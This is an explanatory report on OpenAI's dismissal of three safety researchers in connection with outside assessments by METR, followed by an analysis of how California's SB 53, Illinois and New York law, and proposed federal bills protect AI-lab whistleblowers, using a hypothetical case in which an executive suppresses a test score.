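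OpenAI has continued to work with METR, although the three had feared it would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop. In late October it announced that METR and Redwood Research had assessed its safety systems from inside the company in a pilot project, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. METR was also one of the four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, it will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on the company's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

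By late October METR had hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI had suspected of the leak, according to Balesni. OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR, which makes it less likely that the company dismissed the researchers to get rid of METR. The agreement does not settle whether OpenAI wanted to get rid of employees who argued for giving METR more.

It is also unclear how freely the remaining staff will speak to the assessors. Wang fears they will not dare to be frank, according to a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has an interest in the matter, but staff could be afraid even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because employees who don't know those reasons have to guess which conversations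 are safe.

The November agreements put some limits on how assessors can use employees' remarks. Apollo Research, another of the four groups, may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still use a hint from an employee to find a record that establishes the information. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

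Anthropic has at least told its staff roughly what they can share. When it gave METR employee-like access in October, it said that employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, the internal designs of its models. A similar rule at OpenAI would have helped Korbak and Balesni know what they could discuss with Greenblatt. It would also have kept them from telling him details of OpenAI's designs, although new designs worried them most.

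### A disclosure in the course of duty

OpenAI had assigned Korbak to talk to the outsiders in question, which made him different from a typical whistleblower and could weaken his position if he sued. If everything he told METR fell within his assignment, the company could make the duty-speech argument that he was merely doing his job. If he went beyond the assignment, he may have breached confidentiality. Written terms for the assignment might have shown which conversations he was free to have. In their letter, the three researchers complain that OpenAI dismissed them for conduct that had been normal a month earlier.

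METR does not fit the usual categories of recipient either. It is not a regulator, and nobody there managed Korbak. OpenAI had invited METR in and controlled what it could see, so what Korbak told METR during the inquiry resembled an internal report. But METR publishes its findings and works with OpenAI's competitors, so OpenAI had a legitimate interest in limiting what METR learned.

Greenblatt's position was even more complicated. He worked for Redwood, read logs for METR, had publicly called for the investigation, and had written a proposal about model design that OpenAI's staff were debating. OpenAI wanted him to understand the Hugging Face logs but wanted to keep Astra's design secret, and a single conversation with him could include both. A law that protects reports to an employer or a public authority would not clearly cover such a conversation.

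The researchers' concerns also differed in kind. Korbak and Balesni opposed designs that would make models harder to monitor, which is a disagreement about what OpenAI should build. Managers may decide such questions, even badly, without interfering in anyone's safety work. Korbak's objection to the limits on METR's access is closer to an interference complaint, because an investigator who sees fewer records may reach a different result. OpenAI says the limits protect its intellectual property, which is a legitimate reason. To find out whether it was the real reason, an examiner would need to know which records Glaese and her colleagues withheld and what they expected METR to find in them.

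No outside investigator was available. OpenAI's own security staff investigated the three researchers, and its research leaders then assured the public that the investigation had been thorough. Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. She reports to Glaese, whose approach to METR Korbak had disagreed with. This does not show that Glaese took part in the decision or that either of them acted out of resentment, but an outside investigator would want to ask about both. The researchers wrote to the board's safety committee, but OpenAI's policy gives complainants no right to appeal to it.

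### Evidence that would distinguish retaliation from discipline

Part of the public record favours OpenAI. The company had a reason unrelated to these three researchers to start a leak inquiry, and it questioned other people too. It had also tolerated much open criticism. Before his dismissal, Korbak wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the summer petition to slow down AI development, whose theme of "pacing" Wang had named. Signing it cannot by itself explain why OpenAI dismissed these three.

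Other facts favour the researchers. OpenAI dismissed them about a month after METR published its report, while they were still arguing for outside scrutiny and for models that people can monitor. They say that OpenAI gave them no written reasons, and that what it told them individually differs from what it has since told the press. An employer that changes its explanation may be hiding its motive, but it may also be trying to protect people's privacy or to avoid revealing the designs it accuses someone of leaking.

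OpenAI's most useful files would be its records of how it treated other employees, which could help show whether the dismissals were retaliation. The rule would look like a pretext if OpenAI found disappearing Signal chats on the phones of colleagues who had not campaigned about monitoring and let them stay, but the case for retaliation would be weaker if it dismissed or disciplined them too. An examiner would need to know whom the security team questioned, what it found on each phone, and what happened to each person afterwards.

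OpenAI could show that its leak inquiry led it to the three researchers by producing a dated log of how it started with everyone who had access to the Astra design and narrowed the list step by step. The researchers' case would be much stronger if executives had discussed removing them before The Information published its story, or had complained in their messages about Korbak's demands on behalf of METR.

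Some of the charges should be easy to test. Wang says she asked the company to remove her access to the inbox, so there should be a dated support request, and the mail system should have a record of how often she opened the executive's messages. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt, and whoever gave it can say what it covered. If OpenAI believes a secret document was shared outside the company, it can identify the document, the sender and the rule the sender broke.

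Even complete files might not show clearly whether the dismissals were retaliation. A company can discover a real breach by someone it already wanted to dismiss, which leaves the question of whether it would have dismissed that person for the breach alone. The investigation may also have been mishandled. Balesni told his followers that part of him hoped tired and suspicious people had carried it out badly after a difficult summer. In that case, OpenAI would have treated the three unfairly without retaliating against them.

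OpenAI holds almost all of this evidence. The researchers know what they said and did, but not how the company treated others or what its executives wrote to one another. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over such records, while a reporter or a member of Congress writing a letter can only request them. For now, the public evidence is stronger on the fairness of the procedure than on the motive. If the researchers are right that they never received written details of the charges, OpenAI gave them little chance to respond.

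### The January 2026 dismissal

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation earlier in the year. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. She called the company's charge of sex discrimination against a male colleague "absolutely false", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

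In that case the company named the alleged misconduct, which was unrelated to her objection to the product. An investigator could interview the colleague and any witnesses and decide whether the discrimination took place. If it did not, OpenAI would have to explain why it had dismissed an executive who had just opposed a launch. In October the alleged misconduct overlapped with the safety work. If an investigator confirmed that Korbak had discussed the Hugging Face logs with Greenblatt on Signal, that would prove he broke the rule on channels. It would not show whether OpenAI enforced the rule because of the app he used or because he was helping METR.

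Wang wrote that OpenAI had pushed out others in suspicious circumstances before her and her colleagues. Critics also point to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and thezvi reports his claim that the real reason was his taking security concerns to the board. These cases justify suspicion, but they cannot establish a pattern on their own. That would also require two figures that OpenAI has: how many employees raised similar objections and kept their jobs, and how many were dismissed for mishandling information when they had raised no objection.

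## California's SB 53 and other state laws

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so California law largely determines what its safety staff can report without risking their jobs. Until 2026 they relied mainly on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects employees in every industry who report lawbreaking. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, placed new duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It also added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code, which gives some of their employees further protection. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it conflicts with a federal contract or federal law pre-empts it.

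SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the heavier duties apply to a "large" frontier developer, one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), counted xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), also lists Google and Anthropic among the companies that California or European rules govern. Whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power it has used to train a model, which an employee may know better than any outsider.

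### Two tiers of protection

Section 1102.5 covers every employee. An employer may not punish a worker for giving information to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of a statute or regulation, but she does not have to be right. The section applies even if reporting is part of her job, so an employer cannot defeat her claim with the duty-speech argument.

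SB 53 made this older statute more useful to AI staff because it turned several safety promises into legal duties. A large developer now breaks state law if it ignores its published safety framework or misleads the public about its compliance. Any frontier developer breaks the law if it fails to report a critical safety incident to the state. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves every employee's right to report such violations.

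Covered employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a danger when the developer has broken no law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. For example, a covered employee could report the lawful release of a model that can help someone make biological weapons, if the danger is great enough to meet the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

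It is unclear who belongs to the covered group. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if it causes loss of property. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security could be said to address that risk. A narrow reading might include only members of the safety team, or only those who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then employees near the boundary can't be sure which protection they have.

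### How great the danger must be

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
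- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out some serious dangers. It does not cover a model that helps a criminal gang shut down hospitals if the gang directs the attack, however many patients die. LawAI also notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that a model might threaten hundreds of people in separate incidents without meeting the definition.

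Under the Act, a covered employee may report a foreseeable catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, and any employee may report a violation of the Act that has hurt nobody. Some critics have read the Act more narrowly. The local news outlet San Francisco Public Press reported that, apart from predictions of an extreme catastrophe, employees must wait until a safety problem has caused injury or death. The text does not support that reading. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines which jobs make someone a covered employee. It does not limit what covered employees may report.

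Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the outlet that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. Reasonable cause is a lower standard than proof, but Rosenberg is right that an employee must have some basis for thinking the harm could pass the threshold. Evaluators rarely measure danger in deaths or dollars, and a score on a set of hacking tasks is hard to convert into either.

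### Where a report may go

A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether "federal authority" includes a member of Congress. LawAI thinks it may not. Neither section expressly protects a disclosure to the press or to an outside research group such as METR.

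Section 1107.1 does not list the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from developers, among the recipients of protected disclosures. Section 1102.5 still protects an employee who reports a violation of the Act to the office, such as her company concealing an incident, because the office is a government agency. Her protection is less certain if she warns the office of a danger that breaks no law.

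A large developer must also provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month, it must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused.

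That exception applies only if the employee accuses the officer. If the evaluator in the rerun test reports a missing figure without saying who ordered its removal, the vice-president could receive her report with the other officers, assuming he is one. If she names him, the rule no longer entitles him to see it, though the Act does not forbid a colleague from telling him about it.

The Act does not define a "reasonable" process. LawAI warns that a company could put its own legal department, or an executive whom a report might accuse, in charge of the process, and that the Act does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who used the channel properly may therefore have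 no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies her and retaliates.

### Burden of proof and remedies

Suppose the evaluator tells the Attorney General about the missing 31 per cent result, and a month later the developer dismisses her for sending test data to her personal email account. Under section 1107.1, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her for sending the data even if she had not made the report.

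The developer will struggle to meet that burden if colleagues who also sent data home kept their jobs. The same comparison would matter if any of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 sued under the Act. LawAI finds that similar Labor Code rules help any employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a violation of SB 53.

The evaluator could also ask for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the developer violated the section. The court must consider whether refusing the order would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The developer may still discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

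Lawyers disagree about how clearly the Act provides for monetary remedies. It authorises a court to award legal fees to a successful plaintiff, but Luskin criticises it for not specifying back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and expects long disputes over what employees can recover. She also notes that it lets employers require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to employers, assumes that covered employees may seek damages for any harm they suffer. The Act preserves remedies under other California laws, so an employee could combine several claims.

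State penalties for retaliation are small for large AI developers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative puts the maximum at $10,000 per employee for each violation and notes that employees at leading developers often earn well into six figures. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for violating its safety framework, a hundred times the maximum for retaliating against the person who reported the violation. A private lawsuit may be a greater deterrent than either penalty, especially if it forces executives to disclose their messages.

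### The published framework as a route for interference complaints

SB 53 does not mention interference with safety work, but it might still cover a complaint about such interference indirectly. A large developer must follow its published framework and must not misstate its risks. An executive who orders staff to break the framework may therefore cause the company to break the law, and any employee may report that. This argument depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

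SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the Attorney General can seek penalties if it does not. A frontier developer with revenue below the $500 million threshold does not have this duty, but it must still avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Whether an order breaks a developer's framework depends on the framework's wording. The Act requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and internal governance, but it does not set how strictly the company must test. The order in the rerun test would break OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but would be allowed under a framework in which the company promised only to "evaluate cyber capabilities". A developer could also publish a modest framework to satisfy the Act and keep its stricter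 rules in a separate, voluntary policy.

The evaluator's case may also depend on what the test measures. The Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and its definition of those risks excludes cyberattacks that people direct. If the 20 per cent threshold in the rerun test concerns how much a model helps human hackers, the developer could argue that the Act does not cover that part of its document. The evaluator would have a stronger case if the threshold concerned attacks that a model carries out on its own.

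Management may also change the framework, but a large developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. The vice-president's company could therefore lawfully raise its threshold from 20 to 35 per cent, release the model without the added safeguards, and publish its reasons afterwards, though this would expose it to public criticism. The Act does not require the reasons to be good. In the rerun test, the vice-president had staff alter the measurement through a private instruction to a team lead, but such an instruction does not change the company's framework, and the published threshold remained in place.

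A developer can also write exceptions into its framework. If it gives executives the final decision on a release, as OpenAI's does, they can reject the safety staff's recommendation without violating the framework. The Act helps the evaluator only if someone breaks a rule the company has committed to follow.

The Act's rules on reporting and false statements give her a firmer basis. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must not make a materially misleading statement about its compliance with the framework. A report that gives only the 14 per cent result and implies that the model stayed below the threshold under proper testing is materially misleading, because the missing figure would have triggered extra safeguards.

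The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Executives who approved the report without knowing about the first run might rely on that defence. The company would find it harder to use if a court attributed the vice-president's knowledge to the company. The company also could not easily call the omission a redaction, because the Act allows redactions only for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and normally requires the company to describe and justify them.

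The text clearly allows any employee in California to report such a violation, but the report is not a true interference complaint. The Attorney General would ask whether the company broke its framework or misled the public. Answering that might involve investigating who gave the order and why, but the Attorney General has no duty to decide whether someone interfered with the evaluator's work.

Some interference breaks no rule in SB 53. If a manager tells an investigator to play down a critical safety incident so that the company can avoid reporting it within the 15-day limit, an employee can report the violation. The same instruction may be lawful if the incident does not meet the Act's definition. A manager who withdraws computing time from a test because its early results look bad may also break no law, unless the company committed in its framework to completing the test.

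### The four people in the rerun test

Under almost any reading of the Act, the evaluator is a covered employee if her tests concern risks within its scope. Her strongest complaint would be that the company published a misleading risk report or breached its framework, because a score of 31 per cent does not by itself suggest a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. She can make this complaint without having heard the vice-president's order, because she can compare both results with what the company published.

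Her lead has the same protection but is more exposed, because she passed on the order. The Act's civil penalties apply to the developer rather than to individual employees, but the Act does not guarantee the job of someone who took part in a violation. If the company dismissed her for helping to alter the result, she could still sue, and the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her even if she had not reported the interference. That would be difficult if the company had not punished the vice-president who gave the order.

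The engineer is an outside employee who is probably not covered, though a broad reading might include him if his work extended to protecting model weights. He can report a violation under section 1102.5. The repeated job alone would hardly give him reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law, but he has stronger grounds once the company publishes its risk report and he sees that it describes only the weaker test. The Act does not require the company to let him use the anonymous channel, although OpenAI opens its own to all staff.

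The contractor has no protection under section 1107.1 unless he can persuade a court that he is the developer's employee. LawAI thinks that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might succeed, and Greenberg Traurig warns developers about California's broad definitions of employment. He may have some protection against retaliation by the firm that pays him, because section 1102.5 forbids an employer to punish its employee for reporting a violation of law and does not expressly require the employer itself to have committed the violation. Even if section 1102.5 does protect him in this way, the developer could end its contract with his firm.

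### Why contractors and advisers dropped out

Earlier proposals would have protected more people. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered contractors, advisers and board members. Newsom then commissioned an expert panel, which recommended in June 2025 that the state protect contractors and other third parties as well as employees.

SB 53's whistleblower protections widened and then narrowed as the bill moved through the legislature. The March 2025 version protected all employees who reported a critical risk, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It did not cover contractors, but the bill had added them by the summer, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments between 2 and 5 September removed contractors and left only covered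 employees protected for reporting dangers that broke no law. Not all the changes favoured developers, since the final Act lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. But the March version had also covered cyberattacks without requiring that the model act alone.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, gave San Francisco Public Press the clearest explanation of the September changes. Companies had warned that their business would suffer if insiders revealed proprietary information. Gandhi said that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the sponsors wanted to balance public safety against trade secrets. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the outlet he could not recall the details, and his office declined to identify who had taken part. His staff confirmed that he had held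 talks with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, and that Anthropic had given technical assistance. None of this shows who asked for contractors to be removed.

Critics object that the September changes excluded people well placed to see danger. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, write that protections for outside evaluation organisations were dropped at the last minute. A non-disclosure agreement can therefore forbid such an organisation from taking an ignored warning to a regulator. San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors, so covering them in California would not have been new.

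The trade-secret argument is strongest against public disclosures, which SB 53 does not expressly protect for anyone. California's public records law exempts reports from covered employees, and the Attorney General must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing those reports with another part of government. The sponsors' other concern, that wider protection would bring more unfounded claims, is harder to dismiss because a contractor may see only part of a project and may work for several rival developers. But courts can already reject weak claims for lack of reasonable cause, and they could have done the same with claims from contractors.

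### What the Attorney General does with a report

Covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, which serves all industries. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had suggested a dedicated hotline or office for AI disclosures. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of existing law, the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate government authority "for review and possible investigation". During the initial review, whoever handles the call must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential. LawAI and Luskin both criticise SB 53 for lacking confidentiality in outside reporting, but the hotline law does provide it at least during that initial review.

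The duty to refer a call does not guarantee an investigation. SB 53 sets no deadline for answering an employee and does not require the Attorney General to tell her the outcome. He may pass her report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies. Only he can sue a developer for civil penalties under the Act, so an employee cannot enforce the framework herself if he decides not to. If she reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, LawAI finds no clear mandate for him to intervene.

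A useful answer also requires technical skill. Ganz and Koch reported that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert. They also cite an AIWI survey of staff at leading developers in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They do not say how many people responded, so readers cannot tell from the survey how widespread that view is.

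From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. No official count appears to have been published before that date. The annual report may not show how often developers interfere with safety work, because the Act does not require a separate figure for interference, and reports from other employees under section 1102.5 need not be included.

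The office's suit against OpenAI gives some idea of how it uses its other powers. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept running tests despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. These allegations resemble a claim that a developer violated its SB 53 framework, but the caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead. Unfair competition law covers unlawful practices, so a breach of SB 53 might still become relevant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

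The suit also shows why the office needs help from insiders. It alleges that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who answers that request if she has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of law.

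In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company in a California state court, claiming it had fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok, including safety and discriminatory bias (Berg, 2026, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). Bias alone would not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, though he might have claims under other laws. No court appears to have decided a retaliation claim under section 1107.1.

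### Illinois and New York

Illinois's general Whistleblower Act already protects some reports of dangers that break no law. Since January 2025 it has covered employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, without requiring 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state's AI measure, SB 315, would protect safety staff better than the Act does if it covered independent contractors or required an official to examine complaints about altered results.

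New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI that takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 in most respects, according to Kodama and Chen, though it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. New York relies on its existing law to protect whistleblowers. LawAI describes that law as broader than California's because it includes contractors and covers significant harm to even one person. If the rerun test had happened in New York, the engineer could have reported a substantial danger without having to show that he was a covered employee, and the contractor might also have been protected. Both would still have needed reason to believe that the hidden result revealed a danger or a breach of law.

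## Federal bills and securities law in the United States

An evaluator at a private AI company has little protection under federal law. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers only government employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law otherwise protects private workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that warnings about AI rarely qualify. Members of Congress have proposed closing this gap. Securities law already closes a small part of it by protecting staff whose warnings bear on what a company tells its investors.

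### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish current or former employees and independent contractors for reporting an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation. The protection would not depend on a person's team or duties, so safety evaluators would have the same protection as other staff.

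An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An AI violation is either of the following:

- a breach of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

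A person need only reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these definitions. The danger provision covers reports even when the company has broken no law, and its threshold is much lower than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has protected reports of "substantial and specific" dangers for decades, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic.

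A whistleblower may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or a member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they may report to a supervisor or to anyone they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or deal with the problem. The bill also protects people who assist an official investigation. It does not mention the press or outside research groups, so Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR would not have qualified for protection.

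Employers could use the requirement that the report be a "lawful act" to contest protection. A developer could argue that an evaluator broke trade-secret law by giving an agency her test records. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

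A whistleblower who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, under a procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers who report safety problems. Once the whistleblower had shown that the report contributed to the retaliation, the employer would bear the heavier burden of proof, as under SB 53. If the Secretary had not decided within 180 days, the whistleblower could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

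Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year period for bringing a claim, but that period applies to the lawsuit. A complaint to the Secretary must come first, and the airline procedure allows only 90 days for it. An evaluator who lost her job on 1 March would have to complain by 30 May, and if she waited until then, she could not sue before late November.

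If she wins, she gets her job back with her seniority intact, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract can waive these rights or require her to go to arbitration first. The Secretary must notify everyone she names, so the vice-president in the rerun test would learn that she had accused him. The procedure deals only with the retaliation, and the bill does not require any agency to investigate the danger she reported or give anyone the power to correct a risk report.

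### Whether interference fits the definitions

The bill does not mention interference, so the evaluator in the rerun test would have to describe the vice-president's order as something else. The term "AI security vulnerability" does not fit, because the test measured what a model can do to other people's computers, not whether someone could steal the model. The term would help a security tester whose manager told her to hide the fact that outsiders could copy a model's weights, because she could report the vulnerability itself.

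Federal law gives her slightly more legal support. No federal statute yet requires developers to follow their safety frameworks, but the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. She could argue that the developer deceived customers by leaving the higher score out of its published risk report. The argument would be stronger if customers relied on the report when deciding to buy.

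Her best argument rests on the danger provision. The developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 20 per cent, so it evidently thought such a model dangerous. It avoided adding them by hiding the 31 per cent result. The company would answer that a test score shows a general ability rather than a specific danger. When civil servants make such claims, courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how serious it would be. An evaluator can usually say more about how serious the harm would be than about its likelihood or timing.

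She would have almost no claim if both scores were below the threshold. Suppose the proper test gave 18 per cent and the vice-president had the team report 6 per cent. The company would owe no extra safeguards under its framework at either score. He would have interfered with the test just as much, but she would struggle to identify a danger that the company failed to address.

The evaluator could use the original numbers to report what she knows, even without having heard the order. Her lead has better evidence and the same protection, but the bill offers no leniency to someone who carried out an improper order. It also protects employees for giving information but not for refusing to obey, so if the lead had refused to rerun the test, she would have been safer telling a senior manager why than simply declining.

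The engineer gains the most compared with SB 53, because he does not have to show that managing risk is part of his job. But he did not know the scores, so he might not have had a reasonable belief that there was a danger.

The contractor's protection is less clear because another firm pays him. He is a covered individual as that firm's employee, and the firm could not punish him for going to a regulator. But the bill protects internal reports only if they go to people at his own employer, so a complaint to the developer's hotline might not be protected. As in California, the developer could also end its contract with his firm.

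### What has happened to the bill

The bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labour law. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode AI, supported the bill in a letter to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy. Sen. Grassley's office publicised the letter and argued that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI staff from approaching the government, including Congress.

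In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 as introduced already covered them.

In late September, Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November.

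Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with majorities of 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress had not finished the defence bill at the start of December, so the amendment could still have become law as part of it. Otherwise, the proposal will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The change of majority will not necessarily hurt it, because half of its original sponsors are Democrats.

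### The House draft of June 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports Grassley's proposal, but his own draft offered narrower protection. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a discussion draft in June. Section 113 copies the Senate bill's provisions on report recipients, procedure and remedies almost word for word, and also covers contractors. But it omits security vulnerabilities and defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or operation of AI.

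A cross-reference may preserve the danger provision. Section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law on federal civil servants. One covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, gross mismanagement and abuse of authority. If the cross-reference gives private employees the same protection, an evaluator could report a danger that breaks no law, and might be able to report the vice-president's order as an abuse of authority. A company would argue that those paragraphs concern misconduct in government. The other paragraph protects civil servants who refuse orders to break the law, which could help a team lead who refused to hide a score. Unless the bill is drafted more clearly, courts would have to decide how much of this applies outside government.

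Other parts of the draft would make section 113 more useful in the rerun test. Like SB 53, section 111 would require a large developer to follow its published framework and forbid knowingly misleading statements about compliance in the report that accompanies a new model. If the hacking test fell within the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, the evaluator could report a breach of federal law without having to show that the model was dangerous. In this respect, the draft would help her more than the Senate bill would, although it is weaker on dangers that break no law.

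The advantage would not last long, because developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and section 111 would expire two years after that unless Congress renewed it. Section 113 has no expiry date, so staff would still be protected, but developers would no longer have the federal duties whose breach staff could most easily report.

### The FRONTIER Act and state law

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was split into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The safety rules became the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Its main requirements, according to Saxena, are publishing information about models, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and submitting to outside review.

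Protection against retaliation is not on that list. The House referred the bill only to its commerce and science committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, although complaints to the Secretary of Labor would normally concern the committee on education and the workforce. Together, these suggest that the bill omits section 113, but a summary and a referral are not enough to confirm it. A separate House package, the American Leadership in AI Act of April 2026, includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

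Staff in California could lose protection if Congress overrides state law. S. 1792 has no provision overriding state law, so staff could use federal and state protections together. The June draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but it exempts laws of general application, such as section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. That section covers reports of both federal and state violations, so it could also protect staff who report breaches of the new federal duties.

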